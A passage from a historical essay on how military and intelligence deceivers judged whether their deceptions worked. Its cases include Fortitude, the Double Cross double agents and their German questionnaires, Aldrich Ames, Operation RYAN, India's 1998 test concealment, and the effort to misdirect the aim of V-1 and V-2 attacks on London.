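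Roger Hesketh made the most detailed comparison. He had been in charge of controlled leaks at Eisenhower's headquarters, and between 1945 and 1948 he wrote a history of Fortitude, published only in 2000. He set the double agents' messages about the supposed Allied forces beside the German intelligence reports of the following days to see which items had got through. The comparison showed that the agents, above all Garbo and a Polish officer code-named Brutus, had supplied most of the false picture. Fake radio traffic and dummy equipment had contributed much less.

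Hesketh was assessing his own side of the operation, so his account needs some caution, but other evidence supports him. The Germans could fly few reconnaissance missions over England, so they had little chance to see dummy landing craft. Coldspur concludes that the Germans relied almost entirely on the agents and lacked the means to interpret the large volume of fake signals. Tavares gives the radio deception more credit, but also notes that German listening units in Norway had moved forward to Finland to work against the Russians, so nobody was listening to some of the fake traffic.

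The Allies could not easily have discovered this while the deception was running. The agents, the radio operators and the dummies all supported the same story. This made the story more convincing, but when it appeared in a decrypt, the Allies could not tell which channel the Germans had believed. To find out, the planners would have had to give each channel a slightly different detail and see which version came back, at the risk that the Germans would notice the contradictions.

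An intelligence officer at the German high command noted on the German copy of Garbo's message of 9 June that it confirmed the view they already held, that another attack would come elsewhere. Hesketh reports that when British interrogators showed the message to Field Marshal Keitel, the head of the high command, he said he was 99% certain that it explained the change of plan. The two are consistent if the message gave Hitler a reason to act on something he already believed. But the note deserves more weight because it was written at the time, whereas Keitel was a prisoner recalling a hectic week with the suggested answer in front of him.

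Hesketh was still astonished that men in such responsible positions had been so wrong "on such slender evidence". Their own files fully explained what they had relied on, but that explanation came a year or more too late to help the deceivers.

### A source inside the CIA

Intercepted messages contain only what the target chooses to transmit. A spy inside the target's intelligence service can also report on doubts, arguments and drafts. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who worked on counterintelligence against the Soviets, became such a source in 1985, when he began selling secrets to the KGB. He kept selling them to the KGB, and then to its Russian successor, until his arrest in February 1994.

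Ames identified most of the CIA's important Soviet agents to Moscow, which executed at least ten people as a result. Unlike some of the later leaks, this case also involved deception, because Moscow took advantage of the loss of those agents. John Deutch, then director of central intelligence, told Congress in 1995 that Moscow had fed selected information to the United States through agents it controlled. CIA officers had known or suspected that some of these agents were under Russian control, yet sent dozens of their reports to senior policymakers without a proper warning.

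For a deceiver, Ames was in some ways a better source than Ultra. He passed on finished intelligence reports, which gave the CIA's conclusions and often the reasons for them. He also knew how the agency ran its own double agents and checked its sources, so he could tell Moscow something about how it detected deception. Because his job included deciding whom to trust, the KGB could ask him directly, while the British had to work out from scattered decrypts whom the Germans trusted.

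Ames was much slower, however, because he left documents at hidden sites around Washington and met his handlers abroad, sometimes only once a year. A deceiver could plan a campaign of several years around that schedule, but could hardly use it to adjust a false report before the next one was due. Ames also changed jobs several times and could report only what each post let him see. Deutch's account establishes that Moscow deceived the CIA and had a source who knew how the CIA judged its agents, but not that Moscow changed a particular false report because of what Ames had said about the last one.

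### The leaks of 2023 and 2025

Leaked documents take an attacker no effort to obtain, but the attacker cannot decide when they will appear. In early 2023, Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted photographs of classified American documents in a small chat group on Discord. Copies spread, and newspapers reported on them in early April. The case involved no deception of American intelligence, so it shows only what such a leak can contain.

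The leaked documents included estimates of when Ukraine would run out of certain air-defence missiles and doubts that its coming offensive would gain much ground. Several also laid out the figures or reports behind these conclusions. Markings showed that some items came from intercepted communications, which warned the people concerned that the United States was listening. The leak gave Russia a rare look at conclusions, reasons and methods together. But many of the documents dated from late February and early March, so they were around five weeks old when the press found them, too old to show a planner whether the previous week's decoys had worked.

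The leak also showed that a stolen assessment can be altered before it reaches the reader. When few people had seen the originals, someone edited a slide on casualties to show fewer Russian and more Ukrainian dead, and the false version circulated on Telegram. Because the leak was public, the Americans knew what they had lost and could start changing their methods, whereas the Germans kept using Enigma until the end of the war.

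The June 2025 leak came much faster. On 22 June, American aircraft and missiles struck three Iranian nuclear sites, at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Two days later, CNN and *The New York Times* reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, had concluded in a preliminary assessment that the strikes had set Iran's programme back by only months. President Trump insisted that the strikes had obliterated the sites, and his officials stressed that the agency had low confidence in its assessment. The next day, John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, said that the strikes had destroyed key facilities that would take years to rebuild.

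No public evidence shows that Iran was trying to deceive the assessors, so this case too only illustrates the channel. The press reports revealed one agency's early conclusion but very little about its reasons or methods of measurement, and the president, who would decide on any further strikes, publicly rejected that conclusion. Suppose Iran had faked extra damage to discourage another attack. The leak would have suggested that the fakery had failed to fool the Defense Intelligence Agency, while the president's statements would have suggested either that it had fooled him or that he would have said the same thing anyway.

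At the end of June, *The Washington Post* reported that the United States had intercepted a conversation in which Iranian officials called the damage less severe than they had expected. The officials may have been right, but an intercepted assessment is only as reliable as the information behind it, and they may have known little about the state of halls deep underground.

### What India learned from a protest

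Occasionally the target reveals what it has seen. In late 1995, American satellites photographed what looked like preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. The American ambassador, Frank Wisner, protested to the Indian government and reportedly showed officials a satellite picture. *The New York Times* published the story in December, and India did not test at that time. When India did test, on 11 May 1998, Washington learned of the explosions from the Indian prime minister's announcement.

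A common and plausible explanation is that India had learned from the protest what the analysts were looking for. In 1998, Indian engineers did much of their work at night, returned vehicles to their usual places before morning, covered cables and disguised the earth from their digging. Scientists at the site wore army uniforms. Most of these measures hid signs that overhead images might have shown. If so, India learned both the analysts' conclusion and part of their detection method more than two years before it needed them, which did not happen in any other case here.

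But India had other ways to learn the same things. It could predict when satellites would pass overhead, and its own imaging satellites could show it roughly what the test site looked like from space. Those images would have been a physical version of the surrogate model, and similarly inexact, because American cameras were sharper. The army had also dug some of the shafts in the early 1980s, which left less new work to hide. The protest may have told India which signs mattered most, but the public record doesn't show how much India learned from it and how much from other sources.

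The concealment may not have been decisive. Retired admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure for the CIA, put much of the blame on an assumption among analysts and policymakers that India's new government would behave as Washington would in its place. News reports at the time said that a satellite had photographed signs of preparations hours before the first explosion, but that no analyst looked at the pictures until afterwards. If so, the failure was in reviewing the images rather than in collecting them.

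India could not have known any of this in the spring of 1998. It had learned from the American protest in 1995 that its preparations were visible. This time no protest came, but that could mean either that the analysts had missed the preparations or that Washington had noticed them and was still deciding what to say.

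## Questions sent to double agents

A protest like the American one in 1995 is unusual, but an intelligence service routinely gives away similar information because it has to tell its spies what to look for. The questions and orders it sends them are called tasking, and a state that secretly controls one of the spies can read them. In the invented case, suppose the rival asks a spy near the northern border how many launchers are in the clearing on the morning after the satellite pass. If that spy is a double agent, the planners learn that the decoys fooled the sensor and probably the model. They cannot tell whether the analyst behind the question believed the label and wanted a better count, or thought the launchers looked like dummies.

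### The Double Cross system

The fullest account of this channel is the report that Masterman, an Oxford historian, wrote for MI5 in the summer of 1945. He had chaired the committee that supervised Britain's double agents, so he was judging his own work. MI5 had files on about 120 of these agents, although many of the cases came to nothing. Some had volunteered, while others had landed as German spies and changed sides after capture, often to save their lives.

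A section of MI5 called B.1.a ran the double agents in Britain. Each important agent had a case officer, who looked after his pay and housing, helped with his messages and tried to see the work from the agent's point of view.

New agents had to tell the truth, because the Germans would believe a lie only from someone whose earlier reports had proved accurate. Building that record took months and often years. When the Germans asked about an airfield, MI5 tried to send the agent, or someone in his place, to look at it as cautiously as a real spy would. The Air Ministry then reviewed the draft report and might cross out three-quarters of it. MI5 filled the gaps with invented material, which also needed approval.

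The Twenty Committee, named after the Roman numeral XX, or "double cross", met weekly from January 1941 to May 1945. Its members came from MI5, MI6 (the foreign intelligence service), the armed forces and the home defence authorities. It mainly decided which true information double agents could give the Germans, weighing the harm each item might do against what a trusted agent might achieve later. It also had to keep the agents from contradicting one another on important facts without making their reports suspiciously alike.

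An agent who ignored the Germans' questions would soon have lost their confidence, so Britain had to answer each one with at least some accurate information. Early in 1942, the army's Home Forces command argued that controlling the enemy's spies was useless if it meant giving away too much. It asked whether Britain might do better to close the agents down and leave the Germans to build a new network from nothing.

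### What the Germans wanted to know

Masterman listed gaining evidence of German plans as one of the system's seven purposes. He argued that an intelligence service asks about what it expects to need. The Germans would not ask many questions about defences in south-east England if they meant to land in the south-west. If they stopped asking about ground and beach defences, he wrote, that was "a clear indication" that they had abandoned the invasion.

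"Clear" is too strong a word for the evidence from any single agent. The Germans might have stopped asking about a subject because they had found the answer in aerial photographs, no longer trusted the agent, or had given the subject to someone else. Their intelligence stations also had different interests. Brussels asked about the Dungeness peninsula and the railway between Dover and Canterbury, Hamburg wanted weather reports and air force information, and Oslo showed little interest in military matters. An agent's questions might change only because a different station had taken over.

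The inference is much stronger if agents working for several stations all stop being asked about beaches but still receive other questions. The British could make such comparisons. Their index for 1941 and early 1942 included questions about 288 airfields, air force stations and bombing ranges. During the Battle of Britain, most of the airfield questions concerned fighter bases. When British bombers began their offensive over the Continent in 1941, the Germans became more interested in bomber bases.

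Questions about food changed too. In the autumn of 1940, the Germans asked where Britain kept its food and encouraged one agent to arrange sabotage of the warehouses, which fitted plans for an invasion. By the following spring they were asking more about rations and prices, which fitted plans for a long blockade. They had also told some agents to lie low and take no risks. In August 1941, the British concluded from these signs that the Germans had given up on any large offensive against Britain in 1941 and were saving their agents for 1942. Home Forces had already reached the same view from other evidence.

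Then the Germans began asking about food stores again. These questions could have been preparation for an invasion, since an army would need to find food, or an attempt to estimate how long Britain could withstand a blockade. The British decided that they pointed to a tighter blockade, and had good reasons, including the Germans' interest in deliveries from the United States.

Before the Allied landings in North Africa, the British used double agents to suggest attacks on Norway and northern France. On 18 October 1942, three weeks beforehand, the Germans asked an agent code-named Dragonfly whether he thought a new operation was coming, and added, "Atlantic or Africa?" They mentioned neither Norway nor France. This hinted that the deception had not captured their attention, and Masterman later concluded that it was not the main reason the landings surprised them. But the question did not show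 that they had guessed the real plan, because most of them expected a smaller attack on Dakar, which is in Africa and on the Atlantic.

Questions also reveal the asker's assumptions. Between March and July 1942, the Germans asked at least five times about a British "crusher" tank that did not exist. The British could see that the Germans believed in this tank, but did not know where the Germans had heard of it. If the British had invented the tank and mentioned it in only one agent's reports, it would have worked as a tracer, like Garbo's convoy.

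### How an answer shaped the next question

The British also influenced which questions the Germans asked. If the Germans were asking an agent in East Anglia awkward questions about local troops, he could say that he had heard rumours of big troop movements in Scotland and offer to go there. Masterman reports that the Germans could seldom resist. Their next questions would be about Scotland, and the British had answers ready for those.

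This technique helped the deceivers control the conversation, but it made the questions less useful as evidence. If the Germans asked about Scotland after an agent had suggested it, their question showed that they had read his report and thought it worth following up, but not what they would have asked without his prompting.

A question could also shape what an agent reported. Before Garbo came to Britain, the Germans asked him whether armoured units were moving south through Hertfordshire and Bedfordshire. A little later he reported such units moving south through Guildford. He was in Lisbon and had taken the idea from the question. The Germans thus received their own guess back as apparent confirmation, and any later question about those units would have stemmed partly from their first one.

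When a question builds on new information, it can be hard to tell where the enemy got that information. In February 1941, the Germans asked an agent code-named Tricycle whether the Vickers company had a factory beside the airfield at Hawarden, near Chester. In June they told another agent, Tate, exactly where the factory stood and asked him for the location of an underground one. By then they were evidently sure of the first factory, but they could have learned of it from Tricycle's answer, from a photograph or from someone else. The new question was therefore weak evidence that they had believed Tricycle.

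Follow-up questions are more informative when they build on false information. In 1941, several agents sent the Germans hints of a British landing in Norway, such as reports of special training in Scotland and advertisements for fishermen who knew the Norwegian coast. The Germans offered two of the agents, Norwegians code-named Mutt and Jeff, a £500 bonus for more exact information about British landing plans. The offer was good conduit feedback, but it did not show that any commander had prepared for a landing. Masterman thought the deception could not have been fully effective because too few real troop movements supported it.

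A deception can also fool its target without prompting any question that the deceiver can use. In 1941, the British passed the Germans a folder of false official papers through the Spanish embassy. The papers exaggerated how vulnerable British airfields were, so that the German air force would bomb them instead of towns. The Germans' questions that year did not reveal whether they believed the papers. The British found out only in 1945, when they captured a German Air Ministry note dated August 1941, whose writer had accepted the papers as genuine and recommended attacking the airfields.

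### Tricycle's questionnaire

Tricycle was Dušan Popov, a Yugoslav whose business interests gave him reasons to travel. By the summer of 1941 the Germans trusted him enough to send him to the United States to set up a large spy network. He carried their questions as tiny photographs disguised as full stops. The British had copies of the questions by 19 August, about three and a half months before Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor. The FBI had enlarged the photographs too.

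The questionnaire filled about three typed pages, and Hawaii took up a third of it. This selection, taken from the full text that Masterman prints, shows how the requests differed:

| Subject | What the Germans asked for |
|---|---|
| American aircraft | Monthly production of each kind, and how many went to Britain and its empire |
| Troops going overseas | Numbers, ships and ports of assembly |
| Armoured vehicles | Exact details of their armour, and how American divisions were organised |
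| Canadian air training | The location and capacity of individual schools |
| Hawaiian airfields | Positions, hangars, workshops and fuel stores at named airfields, with sketches |
| Pearl Harbor | Sketches of piers, workshops, fuel installations and dry docks, and depths of water |

Masterman thought it a fair deduction that Pearl Harbor would be the first place attacked if the United States entered the war, and that plans for the attack were already well advanced. He contrasts the detailed questions about Hawaii with the others, which he calls more or less general or statistical. He overstates the contrast a little, because the Germans also wanted exact information about armour. The strongest evidence in the document is that Hawaii is the only place where they asked Popov to sketch a series of named sites, although his mission was to the United States as a whole and he would probably spend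 much of his time in the eastern states.

The questions also show roughly what the Germans already knew about the islands and what they still wanted to find out. They could name the airfields and knew that a new dry dock was under construction. They were unsure whether the army stored ammunition in the Punchbowl crater and whether two of the airports on their list were the same one.

Other features fit Masterman's reading less well. The Germans did not ask which warships used the harbour, when they were in port, how aircraft patrolled the approaches or where the anti-aircraft guns stood. Other sources may have covered those subjects, but sketches of fuel stores and workshops would also have been useful to a saboteur, or to staff compiling routine target files. The Germans asked about hundreds of airfields and factories in Britain, and that does not mean they planned to attack each one. The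 questionnaire also does not give a date or mention Japan.

Hindsight makes the warning look clearer than it was. Someone who knows that Japanese aircraft dropped torpedoes in the harbour will notice the question about water depth, but to a reader in August 1941 it was the end of an item about minesweepers and dredging. The questionnaire justified a warning that someone had an unusual interest in Pearl Harbor, but not a firm prediction of an attack.

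The British did not give even that warning. They read the questionnaire to the Twenty Committee and sent translations to its military members, but left the Americans to draw their own conclusions. The Americans had the text, but the British knew more about Popov and how highly the Germans valued him. Masterman admits that the British were still unsure of their own judgement and should have risked a snub by pointing out what the document might mean. Neither government made sure that someone who understood the agent explained the questions to the people responsible for Hawaii.

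### The fear of unknown spies

For much of the war, the British did not believe they controlled every German agent in the country. One unknown spy with a good view of a harbour could have exposed a false report about it, and perhaps the agent who had sent it. This fear was reasonable because the Germans had told one recruit to order late breakfasts at a London hotel and wait for a contact to approach him. A parachutist known as Ter Braak also avoided capture, although he seems never to have reached the Germans by radio, and died after his money ran out.

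The instructions to the agents gradually suggested that the danger was smaller. Spies often arrived with the name of someone who could help in an emergency, and this person was nearly always already working for the British. The Germans gave Popov the name of their best and most secret agent in Britain, a man MI5 controlled. In 1941 they arranged for Tate to collect £20,000, which they would hardly have done if they had a safer man available. Ultra eventually confirmed that the British controlled the whole network.

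Masterman concludes that the British had been too cautious and missed chances to deceive. Their caution also limited what they could learn, because an agent who sends mostly true reports rarely tests whether the Germans would accept a bold lie.

MI5 ran one deliberate test of the opposite kind, using a Belgian seaman code-named Scruffy, whose reports someone else wrote for him. MI5 filled the reports with crude mistakes so that the Germans would see that he was under British control. It wanted them to think the British handled double agents badly, so that the agents it ran competently would look genuine. But the Germans went on treating Scruffy as reliable, and MI5 had to drop the case.

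Self-interest helps to explain this failure. It led Abwehr stations to forward almost anything, and it gave officers a reason to defend the spies they had recruited. Their superiors often saw the reports without the details that would have exposed a contradiction. False information did not necessarily discredit an agent, because he might have honestly reported a British trick.

Scruffy's case weakens the evidence from the other agents. If the Germans kept trusting a man whose reports gave him away, their continued questions to a good agent did not show that his reports were convincing. The questions alone also could not rule out that the Germans had seen through an agent and were only pretending to trust him.

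Masterman considered money a rough but generally reliable measure of trust. But it could still be confusing. Early in 1941, an agent code-named Snow returned from Lisbon and said that his German handler had accused him of working for the British, and that he had confessed everything. He also brought back £10,000 from the Germans. MI5 thought Snow had most likely invented the accusation, but it never settled the matter, and closed down his network.

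### Operation RYAN

Forty years later, Soviet intelligence officers abroad received orders to look for signs that the United States and its allies were preparing a surprise nuclear attack. Western accounts call this search Operation RYAN, after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. A posting by the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, describes it as the largest peacetime intelligence-gathering operation in history.

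The search included a computer model, which American documents call VRYAN. The KGB used it to measure the balance of strength between the two sides. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret report partly declassified in 2015, describes the model. It was written by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews intelligence work for the White House. According to the Board, the model was meant to warn when the Soviet Union had become so weak that striking first might be justified. According to a 1988 American intelligence estimate, however, it was meant to show when Soviet weakness might tempt the United States to attack. The model could have served both purposes, since KGB analysts assumed that a decisively stronger America might strike.

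The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* dates the program to 1979. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program that helped it decide when to launch a nuclear war* quotes the Board's report as saying that the program's database held more than 40,000 weighted elements and that Soviet leaders depended heavily on the program.

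Oleg Gordievsky, who became second in command of the KGB's London station, gave the British copies of Moscow's orders. The orders made the search for political and military signs of an attack a top priority and showed roughly what those signs were. By 1984, the Americans knew that KGB and Czechoslovak stations had such instructions.

American analysts disagreed for years about what the orders meant. Two estimates in 1984 said that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict and that their statements to the contrary were propaganda. Another, in 1985, said that Moscow had not meant the orders to leak and had issued them because its leaders were worried about worsening relations. In an estimate from late 1987, analysts doubted that the top leaders had taken the possibility of a surprise attack seriously in peacetime, but the 1988 estimate said that the search had come from concern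 at a high political level.

The Board concluded in 1990 that the fear had been real. It had evidence that the analysts of 1984 lacked, and it is hard to see why Moscow would have secretly kept so many officers busy just for propaganda. But the orders alone could not show whether the leaders expected an attack, thought one possible, or had a domestic reason to exaggerate the threat.

Knowledge of the orders also did not reach everyone who could have used it. In November 1983, NATO practised releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put air forces in Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The American officers in charge did not raise their alert in response. The Board thought this decision was right, but found that the officers had made it by instinct, without any guidance on how Soviet thinking might have changed.

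### Inputs without weights

The most important information about the computer model reached the United States only in the spring of 1987, from a source other than Gordievsky. The 1988 estimate still called the available information incomplete. For about three years, the Americans had known what Moscow was asking its officers to look for but very little about how a computer might combine the answers.

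A small invented model shows why the questions could not fill that gap. It looks for three signs: cancelled leave for bomber crews, ministers moving into shelters, and a call-up of reservists. Each sign (x) counts as 1 if officers see it and 0 if they do not, and the model multiplies it by a weight (w) and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

The model raises an alarm at a score of 5. Suppose officers report cancelled leave and nothing else. If cancelled leave has a weight of 6 and the other two facts have weights of 2, the score is 6 and the model raises an alarm. If cancelled leave has a weight of 2 and the others have weights of 4, the score is 2 and it doesn't. Both versions need the same three facts, so headquarters would send its officers the same three questions.

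Someone who could query the model and see its scores could find the three weights directly by submitting each sign on its own. If VRYAN simply added up 40,000 weighted elements, about 40,000 queries would have recovered all the weights. It may well have worked in a more complicated way, and the orders to KGB officers would not have shown that either.

The orders probably did not give a complete list of the model's inputs. A service asks its spies only for what it cannot easily get elsewhere, and much of the information needed to compare two countries' strength is available from published statistics, satellites or a government's own records. The priority headquarters gives a question is also a poor guide to the answer's weight in the model, because a question may be urgent just because nobody has managed to answer it yet.

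A sudden change in the urgency of the questions might hint at the model's output. The 1988 estimate raised the possibility that VRYAN's results had contributed to the alarm at KGB headquarters about a surprise attack. But speeches, missile deployments and bad relations with Washington could have alarmed the same people. An outsider who saw Moscow's questions become more urgent could not have told whether the computer had produced a worse score or its users had become more frightened for other reasons.

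## Changes in the target's behaviour

Moscow's orders to its officers in the 1980s showed what worried it, but not how it would have responded. Actions such as moving troops or firing missiles are usually better evidence of belief, because they use resources or carry risk. But commanders act for many reasons, and a deceiver who starts looking for signs of success after the event will usually find some.

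### Turning an action into evidence

The best protection against this is to write down in advance what the target would do if the deception worked. In the invented case, the planners might write that a rival who believes in the launchers will send a drone over the clearing within two days and then shell it. They would also need to know how often drones normally cross that stretch of border, because a drone over the clearing is good evidence if none has come for a month but weak evidence if they cross every other day.

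*Like Moths to a False Flame* (Dolan, 2025) describes such a sequence for a decoy command post. Dolan trains intelligence staff at the U.S. Army's National Training Center, where an opposing force imitates Russian and Chinese methods. The force's listening equipment first picks up radio emissions, then a drone checks the location, and then artillery fires. If the drone can't get a good look, scouts may come on foot. The deceiver can draw a different conclusion from each of these reactions.

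| Reaction | What it suggests | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A drone flies to the decoy | Someone thought the radio signals worth checking | A routine patrol |
| Scouts approach on foot | Earlier evidence left someone interested but unsure | A patrol with another purpose |
| Artillery hits the decoy | Someone thought the site worth the shells | Fire at something else nearby |
| Nothing happens | The enemy missed the decoy or rejected it | The enemy believes in it but is saving ammunition |

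Dolan recommends placing air defences near the decoy to shoot down the drone, partly because an enemy who sees such a well-protected site may fire without checking it. That may be good tactics, but if the enemy then shells the decoy, the deceiver can't tell whether the fake tents and antennas would have passed a close inspection.

Dolan also writes that the enemy's actions are the measure of what the enemy believes. This is true only up to a point, because a strike may require very little belief. Suppose a commander fires whenever the expected gain exceeds the cost. If *p* is the probability that the target is real, *v* is the value of destroying it and *c* is the cost of the weapon, the commander fires when

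p > c / v

If a launcher is worth $5 million to the side that destroys it, a $1 million missile is worth firing at anything with more than a 20% chance of being real. For a $1,000 drone, the threshold is 0.02%. Commanders also have to ration their weapons, which raises both thresholds, but firing an expensive missile is still much better evidence that they believe the target is real than sending a cheap drone.

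How much the target's behaviour reveals also depends on the kind of deception. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) distinguishes deceptions that make one wrong answer more attractive from those that simply increase the enemy's uncertainty. The first kind lets a deceiver predict a particular action, while the second should produce delay or scattered forces, which are hard to tell from ordinary caution. The paper also lists NATO's principles of deception, one of which is that deceivers should be able to check with their own sensors whether the deception has worked. Planners who apply this principle have to think about feedback before they choose what to show.

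### When success means that nothing happens

It is harder to tell whether a deception worked when its aim was to keep the target from acting. In the spring of 1944, the Allies wanted to stop German forces near Bordeaux, especially an armoured division, from moving to Normandy. On 15 May, a double agent code-named Bronx telegraphed her bank in Lisbon for £50 to pay her dentist. The Germans had given her a code in which the sum indicated where the Allies would invade, and £50 meant the Bay of Biscay. When the Allies landed in Normandy, the division stayed near Bordeaux instead of moving north at once.

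Masterman suggests only that the telegram may not have been wasted. It is hard to say more, because a division already near Bordeaux needed no new order to stay there, and it might have stayed for lack of fuel, trains or a decision. He was more impressed by a letter of March 1945, in which the Germans asked Bronx to use a similar code to warn them of the next landing. He found it hard to believe that they would have asked if her first telegram had disappointed them. But her warning had been wrong, since no landing had taken place in the Bay of Biscay. The letter is good evidence that the Germans still trusted her, but it does little to show that she had held the division in place.

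An order to stop doing something is easier to recognise. Late in the war, U-boats fitted with a breathing tube could recharge their batteries underwater and wait close to the British coast. Deep minefields were the best defence, but Britain was short of mines and ships to lay them. So from early 1945, the double agent Tate reported minefields that did not exist, claiming that a friend on a minelayer had told him about them. The Germans warned their U-boat commanders and eventually closed 3,600 square miles of sea to them.

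This was a new decision about a defined area, so it was much more informative than a division that stayed put, but it had more than one cause. A U-boat's crew had reported that they had to scuttle it after a mine damaged it somewhere in the general area of Tate's imaginary minefields. They did not give an exact position, and the Germans took the loss as confirmation of Tate's reports. Without that accident, the Germans might have closed less of the sea, or none of it. Masterman says that nobody can calculate the exact benefit.

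### Correcting the aim of the flying bombs

In June 1944, Germany began attacking London with the V-1, a pilotless aircraft loaded with explosives. This gave British deceivers a new source of feedback, because the Germans would want to correct their aim and the British could measure where the next bombs fell.

Evans and Delaney, in *The V1 (Flying Bomb) attack on London (1944–1945)*, count 10,386 V-1s launched against Britain by the end of March 1945, of which 2,420 exploded in the London Civil Defence Region. The V-1s had no pilots to report back, so the Germans asked their supposed agents in London where and when the bombs were landing.

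True answers would have helped the Germans aim, but false ones might have exposed the agents. An aerial photograph could show a crater where an agent had reported none, and news of a hit on a famous building would reach Germany anyway. The deceivers did not know that German reconnaissance aircraft took no photographs of London between January 1941 and September 1944. London's evening newspapers also created a risk by publishing maps of where bombs had fallen in various boroughs.

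The British had a baseline almost at once. The Gazette records that the Germans launched more than 200 bombs in the first 24 hours of heavy attack, from the evening of 15 June, and that 73 of them reached Greater London. R. V. Jones, a physicist who worked on scientific intelligence, saw from the first day's plot that the pattern centred near Dulwich, in south-east London. Masterman puts most of the bombs two or three miles short of Trafalgar Square. If the Germans learned this, they would presumably lengthen the range and hit central London more often.

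In Masterman's account, the plan was to exaggerate the number of bombs that fell in the north and west and, where possible, say nothing about those in the south and east. The Germans would think they were overshooting and shorten their range, which was already too short.

*Double cross*, a statistical study of the later rocket attacks, quotes Jones's recollection of a more elaborate version. Agents would report real craters from bombs that had flown far, but give the times of bombs that had fallen short. If one bomb landed in Hampstead, in the north-west, at two o'clock and another in Dulwich at three, an agent would report the Hampstead bomb but say that it fell at three. A photograph would confirm the crater, and a German officer who matched the time to a launch would conclude that the three o'clock bomb had gone too far. Masterman says that the British used this timing trick only against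 the rockets.

The British also had to correct for a German source known as Ostro, whom they did not control. His reports were almost entirely invented, but the Germans believed him. The British plotted the hits he had invented on a map, worked out their average position, and adjusted the double agents' reports so that all the reports together gave the average they wanted.

### The dispute in government

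If the plan worked, some people would die who would otherwise have lived. The military chiefs of staff approved it, reasoning that the bombs had to fall somewhere and were best kept away from the most crowded areas. Evans and Delaney's figures partly support this reasoning. The inner boroughs north of the Thames had about 10,400 people per square kilometre in 1944, compared with 6,800 in those to the south, which already received more bombs for their size.

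Some civilian departments objected, and the Cabinet turned the plan down because it did not want direct responsibility for which areas the bombs hit. According to Flying Bombs and Rockets, a website on the attacks, the home secretary, Herbert Morrison, was the main opponent, and his colleagues overruled him. Masterman describes a longer process, in which the chiefs of staff resubmitted the plan and obtained a grudging directive in mid-August. Morrison did not object to secrecy as such. He told the House of Commons on 23 June that ministers should avoid helping the enemy "direct his blind shooting" (Hansard, 1944).

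The August directive told the deceivers to continue sending information that would "confirm his belief that he has no need to lengthen his range", and allowed them to strengthen that belief within limits. This matters for judging the result, because the approved aim was mainly to keep the enemy from lengthening his range. The directive came only about two weeks before the launches from France ended, although the word "continue" implies that the agents had been sending such reports for some time.

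### What the average could reveal

British analysts calculated an average landing point for each day's and each night's bombs. Individual V-1s scattered widely, and Evans and Delaney estimate that half of those that reached the London region fell within 12.5 kilometres of Tower Bridge, which they take as the aiming point. But an average can be much more precise than the individual bombs. If the scatter followed a normal distribution, its standard deviation along any one line was about 10.6 kilometres, and the average of *n* bombs had a standard error of

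10.6 / √n kilometres

The British plotted 2,111 bombs launched from France between 22 June and 31 August, or about 30 a day, so the average position of one day's bombs was accurate to about 2 kilometres, and a week's to about 0.7. To be reasonably confident that the aim had moved by 3 kilometres, the British would have needed about 100 bombs before the change and 100 after it, or just over three days' bombs on each side. Detecting a 1-kilometre shift would have taken about 900 bombs on each side, or a month's worth.

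Over the whole ten weeks, the average impact point was in Dulwich, 5.6 kilometres south of Tower Bridge, roughly where Jones had seen the centre on the first day. Evans and Delaney conclude that the deception did not significantly change where the bombs fell, and they cite German missile officers who said they never changed their aiming points.

This is good evidence that the deception did not move the bombs further south, but much weaker evidence that it did nothing, because the August directive was meant to keep the aim unchanged. If the agents had reported truthfully, the Germans might have lengthened the range by five or six kilometres. They may have left it unchanged because the agents told them the bombs were reaching central London, or because they ignored agents when setting the range. Both explanations fit the average and the officers' denials.

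The British could not even be sure that the bombs were missing their target. Wartime documents often give the aiming point as Charing Cross Station, but Evans and Delaney accept that the Germans may have been aiming at Dulwich itself. British engineers estimated the V-1's built-in guidance error at about 3.5 kilometres over a 240-kilometre flight, enough to explain much of the distance between the two.

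The best evidence that the false reports misled someone comes from a captured German map that Jones described. A few V-1s carried radio transmitters, which the Germans used to work out where the bombs landed. The radio data suggested that the bombs were falling short, while the agents' reports suggested that they were going too far. A German had written on the map that the agents were particularly reliable, so something must be wrong with the radio method. The radio data were right, but an analyst had rejected them in favour of the false reports. The note does not show whether anyone at the launch sites then changed a setting.

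### The rockets

The V-2, a ballistic missile that nobody could shoot down, first hit London on 8 September 1944. This time the Germans could calculate when each missile should arrive, so the British reported real hits in central London but paired them with the times of rockets that had landed five to eight miles short.

The two main agents were Tate and a Polish sailor code-named Rover, whose radio a British operator was using in his place. Rover was useful because he had no connection with the other agents, so if the Germans caught him in a lie, they would have no reason to suspect the rest.

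Masterman claims that the deception moved the average landing point east by about two miles a week in the four weeks from 20 January to 17 February 1945, so that it ended well outside London. In a report covering January, MI5 told Churchill there was "some reason to believe" the messages were having an effect. A month later it attributed the shift to the agents "with some certainty". A captured map based on two weeks of agents' reports put the average landing point near Charing Cross, where the British wanted the Germans to think it was.

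A scientist who knew nothing of the deception later estimated how many more people would have died if the rockets had landed, on average, five miles further west. MI5's authorised history gives a figure of 1,300. Masterman took the estimate as a measure of what the double agents had achieved, but the scientist had assumed that the Germans were aiming badly. The estimate measures how many lives were saved because the rockets landed where they did, whatever the reason they landed there.

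*Double cross* tested the claimed movement with the positions and dates of 1,115 rocket impacts across England. Its first criticism is that an average can mix the London impacts with impacts elsewhere. The Germans also fired at Norwich, far to the north-east, and other rockets fell around Southend and Canvey Island, to the east. If the average includes these, a week with more of them looks like a week in which the aim at London moved east. The study separated the London rockets from the others with a clustering method, which groups nearby impacts and estimates the centre of each group. It then followed the centre of the London group through overlapping 14-day periods. The centre moved about but showed no clear drift to the east, and the shifts in January and February were no larger than random ones at other times.

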